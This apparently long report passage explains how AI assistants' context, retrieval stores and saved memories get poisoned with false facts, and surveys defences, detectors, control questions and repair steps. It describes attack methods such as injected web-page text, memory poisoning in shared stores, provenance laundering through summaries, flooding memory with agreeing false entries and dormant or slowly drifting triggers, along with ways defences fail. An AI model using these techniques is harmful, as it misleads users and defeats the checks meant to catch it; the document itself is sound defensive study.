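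Repair depends on how the company trained the model. Like Hilel and colleagues, many companies use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If the company has kept the additional weights separate, it can remove them and return to the original model, but it also loses everything useful the model learned from the logs. Otherwise, it has to restore an earlier copy or train again. Retraining on the same logs will bring back the false cap unless someone has removed the wrong answers.

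## Keeping false facts out of context and storage

A wiki page that falsely gives the hotel cap as 480 euros contains no command, so it can get past a defence that stops nearly every injected command.

*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence of this kind. The model answers each request five times, with system prompts that encourage different lines of reasoning, and software selects the answer that best fits the user's task. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the model tell readers to visit a malicious site. The software should reject that answer because it isn't a summary. If a task has a fixed set of valid answers, such as four news categories, the software takes the most common valid answer. For free text, it groups similar answers, and a second model chooses between the groups.

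On Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest hand-written attack succeeded 54% to 87% of the time without SecInfer, depending on the task, and never with it. The researchers also designed six attacks for someone who knows how SecInfer works. None produced the attacker's result more than 6% of the time, but some still made the model's answer useless to the user. When the attacker knew the exact system prompts, scores on the user's own task fell to 12% or less. Without an attack, SecInfer reduced accuracy only slightly, but each request took about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.09.

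SecInfer does much worse when the attacker's goal is the same kind of task as the user's. When both tasks were to judge whether a review was positive or negative, the defence lowered the attack's success rate only from 90% to 79%. An attacker can add a few critical sentences to a favourable film review, and "negative" is then a valid answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The same problem applies to a false hotel cap, because "480 euros" is a suitable reply to a question about the cap, and the model would read the same false page in all five attempts.

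### Recording who supplied a fact

Provenance labels record where text came from. When an email reaches the assistant, the software can note the sender, the date and whether the sender works for the company, and attach these details to anything the assistant saves from the email. The software should write the label itself, since a hostile email could lead the assistant to write a false one.

Labels can disappear when a model condenses its notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can make an outside claim look like user history, so that "an unknown sender gives the hotel cap as 480 euros" might become "the user's hotel cap is 480 euros". In their tests, attacks through such condensed notes succeeded up to 100% of the time. To prevent this, they had the platform maintain the labels and allow a risky action only if the notes behind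 it came from a source with enough authority. While the labels were intact, no unauthorised high-risk action was carried out, and the assistant could still perform harmless actions that the user had confirmed.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compares five types of defence on eight models, using direct attacks and attacks that disguise a claim's origin. Scoring how trustworthy the text looked let 68% of the disguised attacks through. Information-flow control, which restricts what untrusted data may influence, let through the same share, along with 84% of the direct attacks, because the version tested assumed that the memory was clean. Tracking what each note was derived from resisted false corroboration but not summarisation. The paper reports a 47% failure rate for this defence. The paper's own method, which binds a note's authority to its origin, let no attacks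 through and blocked no legitimate actions. The method's designers ran these tests themselves, so independent replication would be valuable.

Both studies measure actions, and a wrong figure in a reply isn't one. Checks like these could stop the assistant from booking a room at 450 euros because of an outside email, but they would have no action to block if it only told the employee that 450 euros is within the limit.

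*MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory in which each entry carries a cryptographic signature from the user, assistant or tool that wrote it. This makes an entry's author harder to forge, but an honest employee who misreads the policy can still sign a false cap. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) checks memories when an AI agent writes, retrieves or promotes them, or passes them to another agent, but the paper acknowledges that false metadata may evade these checks. In one of its tests, some metadata came from knowing which agents were the attackers, which a real company wouldn't know.

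### Rules for saving

The simplest rule for saving is to keep each user's notes separate. This would stop MINJA, which relies on a shared memory, but it would not protect an employee whose own assistant saves the false figure of 480 from an email.

Forcepoint, the security company behind the travel-booking scenario, proposes that software should inspect every memory before trusting it. According to TechRadar, the software would record each memory's source, the type of source, whether the user had confirmed the memory, and a risk score. Phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", would raise the score, as would an unfamiliar web domain, contact or supplier. Bank details, payment instructions and security contacts would get extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the software would hold the new one until the user confirmed it. ITPro adds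 that the software could reject a high-risk memory, quarantine it or mark it as untrusted.

This is a vendor's proposal, and TechRadar reports no tests of it. According to the article, scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how readily an assistant relies on a false memory that passes the scoring.

The proposal would probably catch Forcepoint's fake booking company more easily than a false hotel cap. "The hotel cap is 480 euros" introduces no new supplier and contains no phrase about future behaviour. Spending limits aren't among the sensitive subjects that TechRadar lists either, so a company would have to add them. (AM-Sentry's middle level has a similar weakness, since it never counts a plain fact as dangerous.)

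Holding contradictory entries until an employee confirms them is more promising, but it works only if the memory already contains the correct cap of 180. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, because one who has forgotten the cap can't verify 480, and one who wants a nicer hotel has a reason to confirm it. A better rule would compare the new figure with finance's table of limits and send any difference to finance.

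Checking memories before saving them takes little time. The filter in *MEMSAD* (2026) takes about two milliseconds per entry and runs only once, whereas a check at reading time has to run for every question. However, the filter looks for anomalies, and a plain sentence about hotels may not be anomalous. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for patterns in the metadata instead. *MemSentry* (2026) describes these patterns as signs such as a burst of entries in a short time or several entries from the same writer. They could expose someone who plants twenty copies of the false cap, but a single false note would not form such a pattern.

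### Deciding which source governs

A company can decide which of its sources is authoritative for each type of question. For hotel spending caps, that would be finance's policy page, not emails, support tickets or saved notes.

An administrator could write this rule into the system prompt. In Jeripity Venkata's test, instructing models to rely on their own knowledge protected them, but that instruction does not help with a hotel cap. The prompt would have to tell the model to rely on the finance page instead, and the model might still follow a more persuasive document.

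Enforcing the rule in the search component is safer. When someone asks about spending limits, the software can retrieve only finance's page, so the model can't repeat a false figure stored elsewhere that it never reads. This takes more work, because someone has to decide which subjects need a governing source and keep that list up to date. The software also has to recognise that "Can I book a room at 450?" is a question about the cap.

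*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a related separation in a memory system, which stores facts linked to a source apart from the assistant's own inferences so that a wrong inference can't corrupt the source material. In the hotel example, the assistant might see an approved claim and infer that 450 euros is acceptable, but that inference would be stored separately from the policy.

Whichever text it uses, the assistant should also show the employee where the figure came from.

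### Taking a vote among documents

Some questions have no official source, so the software has to compare several ordinary ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, an early method that does this with a mathematical guarantee. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers.

The easiest version to understand is a majority vote. Suppose an attacker adds b false passages to the search results, which push out the b lowest-ranked genuine ones. The correct answer is certain to win if, among the genuine passages that remain,

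votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > b

Say the search returns ten passages and every genuine one gives the cap as 180. With four false passages, 180 wins by six votes to four. With five, the vote is tied and the guarantee fails.

That is the best case. The hotel cap may appear on only one genuine page. If the other nine passages are about taxis and breakfast, the model should answer "I don't know" for each. One false page then ties the vote one to one. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no method can reliably find the right answer from the passages alone unless useful genuine passages outnumber false ones.

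Voting is harder with free text because "180 euros" and "the limit is 180" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final reply from the most frequent ones. Another adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the separate runs.

The researchers tested both versions with one false passage among ten. On short-answer questions, PoisonedRAG-style texts misled two small models 37% to 80% of the time without a defence and 9% to 15% with the keyword version. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most 7 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. The loss was larger for longer answers, such as biographies written by Mistral 7B, where the keyword version lowered the quality score from 78.4 to 64.8. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

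The guarantee covers fewer questions than these results suggest. On one question set, Mistral 7B with the keyword version answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, but the guarantee covered only 38%. For that 38%, no single false passage can produce a wrong answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The model may well answer the others correctly too, but there is no proof that it will.

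Later work often also assumes that false passages are rare. In the default test for *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a provable guarantee, one of the eight retrieved passages is false (20%, rounded down).

Votes also have to be independent. If a wiki page, a support ticket and an employee's notes all repeat 480 from the same wrong answer, they would count as three votes for one mistake. Provenance labels could let the software count them as one source.

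### Taking a vote among memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to persistent memory. The software retrieves several memories related to a request and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and the relations between them, and discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", and the model must revise any later plan that resembles a saved lesson.

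The tests used two models, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. The ranges in the first three rows cover four combinations of model and search method.

| Test | Attack success without a defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, at the retrieval stage | 100% | 0–2% |
| Health records, final result | 100% | 6–36% |
| General-knowledge questions, final result | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| Exam questions, memory attacked through ordinary queries | 66–67% | 23–26% |

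According to the abstract, A-MemGuard cuts attack success by more than 95%, but that figure fits the first row much better than the others. The effect on accuracy for harmless requests was mixed. On health records, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 71.3% with one search method and from 76.6% to 75.1% with the other. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose in three of the four combinations.

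A-MemGuard works better when it has more memories to compare. In the health-records test with Llama, the attack's final success rate was 42% with two retrieved memories, 36% with four and 4% with eight. With only one memory there is nothing to compare, so the adapted version of A-MemGuard in the benchmark *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. A new employee whose only note about hotels is the false one would therefore get no protection from the check.

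The method also assumes that most memories are genuine, so an attacker can try to outnumber them with false ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that A-MemGuard stops attacks that add only a few entries but fails when an attacker floods the memory with false entries that agree with each other.

A-MemGuard may be less suited to false facts than to bad advice. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning from harmful memories had a different structure from reasoning from genuine ones, with an average overlap of less than 1%. One of their examples is a memory that advises buying whichever stocks fall fastest. But reasoning from a false fact can have the same structure as reasoning from a true one. For example, "the cap is 480, so a room at 450 is fine" differs from "the cap is 180, so a room at 150 is fine" only in its numbers, and the software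 might not treat that as a large enough difference.

### When the policy really changes

A defence that rejects every new figure would keep out the false 480, but also genuine corrections. Suppose finance raises the cap from 180 to 200 euros. One new page gives 200, and nine older texts still give 180. A majority vote returns 180, and its guarantee now protects the wrong answer. A-MemGuard could discard the memory of the new cap because it disagrees with the others, and save the reasoning behind it as a mistake to avoid. Neither team tests a genuine correction that contradicts most of the older records.

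Neither the wording of an announcement nor its date shows whether it is true. Xiang and colleagues do not treat timestamps as reliable evidence because an attacker can manipulate them. An assistant that always preferred the newest text would correctly switch to 200 on Monday, then switch to 480 on Tuesday when a false email arrived.

| Rule | Finance publishes 200 | An outside email claims 480 |
|---|---|---|
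| Block injected commands | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Follow the majority of texts | Rejects it until most texts change | Rejects it |
| Follow the newest text | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Ask the employee about contradictions | Depends on the employee | Depends on the employee |
| Let only finance's page set the cap | Accepts it | Rejects it |

The last rule works because it depends on who has the right to set the cap, not on how plausible the number is. An employee can still forward the email to finance, and finance can correct its page if the claim is true.

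The old 180-euro cap must also be removed from saved notes and cached answers, which may still contain it after finance updates the page. *Agent Zero Memory* compares how memory products handle updates, though that system's own developers made the comparison. It reports that Mem0 overwrites or deletes the old fact and loses its source. If a false 480 overwrote 180 there, an administrator might have no earlier entry to restore. Agent Zero adds the new fact, keeps the old one, and links both to their sources. That makes a false change easier to undo, but the assistant may retrieve both figures and choose the wrong one unless it has a record that the 180-euro cap ended on Monday.

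If finance's page overrides other sources, anyone who can edit it can change the answer for the whole company, and a typing error would pass every check described above. The company could require a second person in finance to approve each new figure before the assistant uses it. If approval takes a day, employees will get the old cap of 180 for one more day and perhaps book slightly cheaper rooms. The same delay would be much harder to accept if a hospital were correcting a dangerous dose.

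## Detecting changed answers and finding their source

Even if finance approves every new figure, the assistant may still give employees the wrong hotel cap, so someone has to test its answers. Answer drift is a change over time in a system's answers to the same questions. To measure it, a tester compares two probabilities:

p(answer | question, clean context) and p(answer | question, current context)

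The clean context contains only text that someone has checked, such as the approved system prompt and finance's policy page. The current context is whatever the live assistant reads today. Geng and colleagues made much the same comparison when they questioned models before and after a long conversation. If the assistant gives the false answer, 480 euros, in 1 of 20 clean runs and 13 of 20 current ones, it has drifted towards that answer by 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60.

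### Control questions

A control question has a known correct answer, and a tester asks it repeatedly to see whether the assistant's answer changes. The correct answer has to come from whoever is responsible for the fact. A tester who copied it from the assistant might record the wrong figure, 480, as correct and never notice the problem.

One question per fact is too few. For the hotel cap, a small set might look like this:

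| Control question | Verified answer | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| What is the hotel cap? | 180 euros | It tests the fact directly |
| How much can I spend on a room in Lyon? | 180 euros | Different wording may bring up another document or another cached answer |
| Can I book a room at 450 euros? | No | Employees often need the cap without asking for it |
| What is the breakfast allowance? | 15 euros | It shows whether the change extends beyond hotels |

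If the breakfast answer has also changed, the cause is probably something broad, such as a new model or an edited system prompt. If only the hotel answers have changed, a single false entry is more likely. General benchmarks can't replace these questions, because when Hilel and colleagues poisoned a model's ratings, its general-knowledge score hardly changed.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a tester also needs to repeat the questions. If a false cap appears in 30% of answers, asking once has a 70% chance of missing it. Asking five times reduces that chance to about 17%, and asking ten times to about 3%. Repetition also helps prevent false alarms, because a model that occasionally misreads a correct page will give one odd answer and then several right ones.

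The test sessions should not save anything. Otherwise, the tester's questions could end up in the cache or the assistant's memory and affect later answers.

### Adding one part at a time

When a control question fails, the tester can start with the bare model and add the other parts back one at a time, asking the same question at each step. Here is an invented example:

| What the assistant can use | Its answer |
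|---|---|
| The model alone | "I don't know your company's policy" |
| Plus the system prompt | "I don't know your company's policy" |
| Plus the company's documents | 180 euros |
| Plus one employee's saved memory | 480 euros |
| Plus the shared cache | 480 euros |

The first step that produces the wrong answer points to the source, which here is the employee's memory. The earlier change, from "I don't know" to 180, is just the document store working as intended. If the bare model had answered 480, the tester would suspect the weights, especially if the company had fine-tuned the model on its own logs.

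The cache has to stay off until the last step because it can bypass the model. If 480 appears only with the cache on, it comes from the cache. In the example above, the answer was already wrong before the tester switched the cache on, so the cache may also hold a false entry. The tester has to check the cache again after fixing the memory.

An administrator who opens a new account and asks about hotels will get 180, because that account has no saved notes, while the employee's assistant will keep answering 480. To find the fault, the tester needs a copy of the employee's saved notes and probably the employee's permission, since some may be private. If none of the steps reproduces the error, the false figure may be in the employee's conversation, which the tester can replay.

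Adding parts in order can also overstate one part's effect. Suppose a wiki page gives 480, finance's page gives 180, and the model answers 180 until a saved note also mentions 480. The answer changes when the tester adds the note, but the wiki page contributed too. Removing parts one at a time can hide a part's effect. If two notes both give 480, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears responsible until the tester removes both.

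### When the model itself has changed

After a model update, the tester has to compare the old and new versions on the same questions and context. Suppose the old version answered 180 from the company's documents and the new one answers 480, but both answer 180 when they see only finance's page. A false document was probably there all along, and the new model gives it more weight. Returning to the old model would hide the document's effect without removing the document. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so a company should save its control answers before each update.

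A failure caused by a document in a model's memory can be mistaken for a fault in the model itself. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted documents in a store shared by three AI agents that prepared reports together. The documents looked like ordinary compliance policies but led the agents to include identifiers that the rules prohibited. The researchers then applied a method from an existing fault-finding tool to 64 of the resulting failures, and it attributed all of them to the model. A company that trusted this diagnosis would retrain the model but leave the document in place, and would soon see the same failure again.

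Ahad and colleagues also argue mathematically that session logs alone can't settle the question, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. They are right about logs, but a tester can also run the same model without the document, which separates the two explanations.

### How long a false answer can go unnoticed

Companies have too many facts to test all of them every day. As an illustration, suppose an assistant covers 2,000 company facts, one of them poisoned, and a tester checks 100 at random each day. Then

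daily chance of detection = (100 / 2,000) × chance that the false answer appears

If the false answer always appears, the daily chance of finding it is 5% and the average wait is 1 / 0.05 = 20 days. If it appears 60% of the time, close to the average activation rate that Torres and colleagues measured for GhostWriter, the daily chance is 3% and the average wait is about 33 days. At 3% a day, there is a 40% chance that nobody has found the false answer after 30 days.

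The tester can do better with the same 100 questions by checking the 50 most important facts every day and choosing the other 50 at random from the remaining 1,950. The table assumes that the false answer appears 60% of the time.

| Where the poisoned fact is | Daily chance of detection | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with all 2,000 tested at random | 3% | 33 days |
| Among the 50 tested every day | 60% | 1.7 days |
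| Among the other 1,950 | 1.5% | 65 days |

This trade-off is worthwhile if the 50 include bank details, spending limits and safety instructions. Even 33 days is too long to leave a wrong bank account number undetected, whereas 65 days is acceptable for a wrong breakfast allowance.

It is better to ask each question once and repeat it only after a wrong answer. Asking every question three times on the same budget would limit the tester to 33 facts a day and reduce the chance of finding the poisoned fact by random selection from 3% to about 1.5%.

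All these figures assume that the test reaches the place where the false fact is stored. A test run from a central account cannot detect a false note in the assistant's memory for one employee, however often the test is repeated.

### Falsehoods that appear later

The calculation also assumes that the false answer is equally likely to appear every day. *Hidden in Memory* describes false memories that lie dormant and resurface across several later conversations. Testing the assistant the day after it saved a false memory could therefore find nothing wrong.

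Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a computer scientist now at the University of Regina studied this kind of delay in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, following each agent through several steps. The Regina researcher's account in Stuff, a South African technology site, describes four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded, so a security team that stopped watching when the behaviour returned to normal would have missed them.

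The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) that the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access. Neither account gives the share of attacks that the step-by-step checks missed, so the study supports testing over time but doesn't show how much it would help. The study also concerns agents' behaviour in general, not specifically their answers to factual questions.

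A company can keep some test accounts whose memory persists for weeks. These accounts would process ordinary emails and documents, and the tester would run the control questions on them at intervals, without saving the questions. Some questions should include possible triggers, such as a particular city or supplier.

Comparing each answer with the verified one, rather than with yesterday's, can catch slow drift. Suppose a series of notes raises the cap from 180 to 190, then to 200, and so on. An alarm that ignores daily changes of less than 10% would never go off, even after the assistant's answer had reached 480.

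### Tracing the answer to a note or document

Investigators who know that the fault is in the document store still have thousands of pages to search. Logs narrow the search considerably. In their audit of poisoned memory, Gao and colleagues combined records of what the system had saved, what it retrieved for each request and how the output changed when they removed the poisoned entry. They could then tell whether a defence had blocked the entry, the system had failed to retrieve it, or the model had read it without being affected.

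Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, turn the removal test into a score. After a harmful answer, the software deletes one retrieved memory, runs the request again and calculates

influence = harm of the original answer − harm of the new answer

The software measures each memory's influence by comparing the assistant's answers with and without it. If the assistant gives a cap of 480 with a certain note and 180 without it, and a wrong cap counts as 1, the note's influence is 1. A second score measures how much each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. The software combines the two scores, weighting influence at 0.6 and contradiction at 0.4, and deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

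Tests of the audit against MINJA, the attack on shared memory, used three models on exam questions and a shopping task. Before the audit, the attack succeeded 50% to 83% of the time. Afterwards, it succeeded 10% of the time in one of the six tests and never in the other five. With the influence score alone, the attack still succeeded 28% to 48% of the time, presumably because several poisoned memories supported the same answer, so removing one made little difference.

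The audit may not work as well elsewhere. When influence had a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, success rates after the audit ranged from 19% to 40%, so the result depends heavily on a setting that the researchers appear to have chosen using the same tests. One table also gives DeepSeek's rate after the audit as 10%, while another gives zero for the same share of poisoned memories. Tan and colleagues write that the auditor doesn't know the attacker's aim, but their scoring rules count an answer as harmful only if it matches the attack's own answer labels or ends with the purchase of the product the attack promotes. Control questions are a fairer way to score harm, because any cap other than 180 is wrong whatever the attacker intended.

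The audit stopped working when too much of the memory was poisoned. On exam questions, it removed the attack completely or almost completely when up to 20% of memories were poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time. In the shopping task, the audit began to fail somewhere between 15% and 24%. At these levels, the false memories were consistent with each other and no longer stood out. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory instead.

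Similar tools exist for document stores. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer it received, so it suits a company that already knows 480 is wrong. A model examines the documents that the search returns and picks out those responsible. Removing them may bring up other false documents, so the software repeats the search until the top results contain none.

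*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which looks for words in a document that seem designed to become the model's answer, without needing the wrong answer in advance. In the paper's own comparison, TRACE detected poisoned documents better than RAGForensics and took less time per question. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) uses the logged search results to find the exact characters responsible within a document. On a long travel page, it could highlight "480" and leave the other rules alone.

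Detection depends heavily on the kind of false document. Ahad and colleagues found that RAGForensics identified none of their planted policies in 25 scenarios, because nothing in the text looked suspicious. Their own method, which tests whether an entry changes the agents' output, found the responsible entry 87.5% of the time with no false alarms. The sample is too small for much confidence that false alarms are rare. Even if all 25 scenarios had been opportunities for a false alarm, a method that raises false alarms 11% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of raising none.

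They also monitored how widely each document appeared in search results, which perfectly separated their attacks from ordinary documents. This monitoring would be less useful against a false hotel cap, which needs to appear for only one kind of question.

### False alarms

Replaying requests with one memory removed takes too long to do while an employee waits. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the replays in advance and use them to train a smaller model that predicts which memories will change an agent's behaviour. For each training case, they rewrite one memory to remove the suspected harm and run the agent twice from the same point, once with each version. They repeat this three times and use the majority result, so that one random difference doesn't decide it. Four retrieved memories therefore require 12 runs with an altered memory for every decision the agent makes.

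They compared DriftGuard with large commercial models that read the same information and ranked the memories by risk. Claude Opus 5, with worked examples in its prompt, was the strongest of these. The table shows how many harmful memories each method found in an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna when allowed to flag 10% of the harmless ones. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test set | Share of memories that were harmful | Found by Claude Opus 5 | Found by DriftGuard | Share of DriftGuard's flags that were correct |
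|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53.2% | 66.8% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 19% |

In all three test sets, most flags were wrong because harmless memories greatly outnumbered harmful ones. A real company's memory would probably contain a far smaller share of harmful entries. If one memory in 1,000 were harmful and DriftGuard performed as it did on MPBench, only about one flag in 180 would be correct. The company could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more harmful memories.

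DriftGuard may also handle false facts poorly. When it flags a memory, another model rewrites the text to remove harmful instructions or associations and keep harmless facts. A false claim such as "The hotel cap is 480 euros" looks like a harmless fact, so the rewrite could keep it.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that watches for the sequence of actions that follows when a poisoned memory leads an agent to send out private data. Given one attack and one harmless run, it ranks the attack as more suspicious 99% of the time. But it can't block attacks on its own, because the sequence mainly shows that the agent acted on something it remembered, which agents also do constantly during harmless runs. The paper concludes that a system would also have to check the content or purpose of an action before blocking it,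 but it doesn't test such a check.

A detector can also fail by rejecting legitimate documents. Ahad and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, the defence that compares reasoning from different memories, on their policy documents. It blocked 80% of the legitimate ones and missed half of the attacks. These figures call for some caution because the researchers were promoting a rival defence, but a company would soon switch off a detector that blocked so many of its real policies.

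Detectors such as RevPRAG look for signs of poisoning in a model's internal activity, so they rarely suit a rented model.

Before buying a detector, a company should try it on harmless cases that resemble attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026) provides a public set of 12,536 recorded agent runs that includes such cases, and also attacks that the agent noticed and resisted. The set covers injected instructions, so a company worried about false facts would have to add its own examples, such as a genuine notice that raises the hotel cap to 200.

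Control questions produce false alarms too, but these take less work to resolve. If the software wrongly marks 1% of good answers as errors, a tester who asks 100 questions a day gets one false alarm a day. In the earlier example, that is about 33 false alarms for every poisoned fact found. Asking again will clear up most random mistakes, but it won't help if the software rejects "EUR 180" because the stored answer is "180 euros", so a person should read any answer that keeps failing.

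### Approved changes

When finance raises the cap from 180 to 200 euros, the assistant's answer should change. The control question needs a new verified answer at the same time, or every correct reply will set off a false alarm. A register can handle this by recording each approved figure, who approved it and when it takes effect.

Suppose the new cap applies from Monday. On Tuesday, an answer of 200 is correct, 180 probably comes from an old document or a cached answer, and 480 matches no approved figure, so the tester should investigate it. Without the register, the tester would know only that the answers disagreed.

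The register should be separate from the policy page that the assistant reads. If someone in finance mistypes the cap on that page and the control question's expected answer comes from the same page, the assistant's wrong answer will pass the test. For the same reason, the monitoring software must not accept a new answer as correct just because the assistant has given it for a week.

### Restoring the right answer

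Once the tester finds the false text, the company should save a copy with its date and source before deleting the original. That copy may be the only evidence of how the text got in, and the same route may have brought in other false entries.

After deleting the original poisoned text, someone often also has to search saved notes, team pages and the cache for copies. Restarting the assistant won't clear its saved memory. *MemoryGraft* (2025) notes that an agent loads its stored memory from disk each time it starts, so the poisoning lasts until someone purges or replaces that memory.

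Restoring an earlier copy is quicker when there are too many false entries to find individually. The copy has to date from before the false text was saved, which may be long before anyone received a wrong answer. Ahad and colleagues describe a scenario in which a planted document had been in the store for three months when the compliance team noticed the problem. Going back three months would also undo every genuine correction made in that time, including the new cap of 200. The company can restore those corrections from the register of approved changes without trusting the poisoned store. If the false cap is in the weights, the company has to restore or retrain the model instead.

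The tester then repeats the control questions that failed, with the affected employee's memory and the cache switched on. One correct answer isn't enough, because a system that still has the fault can also answer correctly by chance. If the false figure used to appear 60% of the time, such a system would give four correct answers in a row only 2.6% of the time. If the figure appeared 5% of the time, the tester would need 59 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%. A further test some weeks later can find notes that were dormant during the repair.

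None of this corrects what employees have already been told. The company can use its logs to find everyone who received the false cap and send them the right one, preferably before they book. Finance may also have to decide how to handle claims from people who relied on the assistant's answer.
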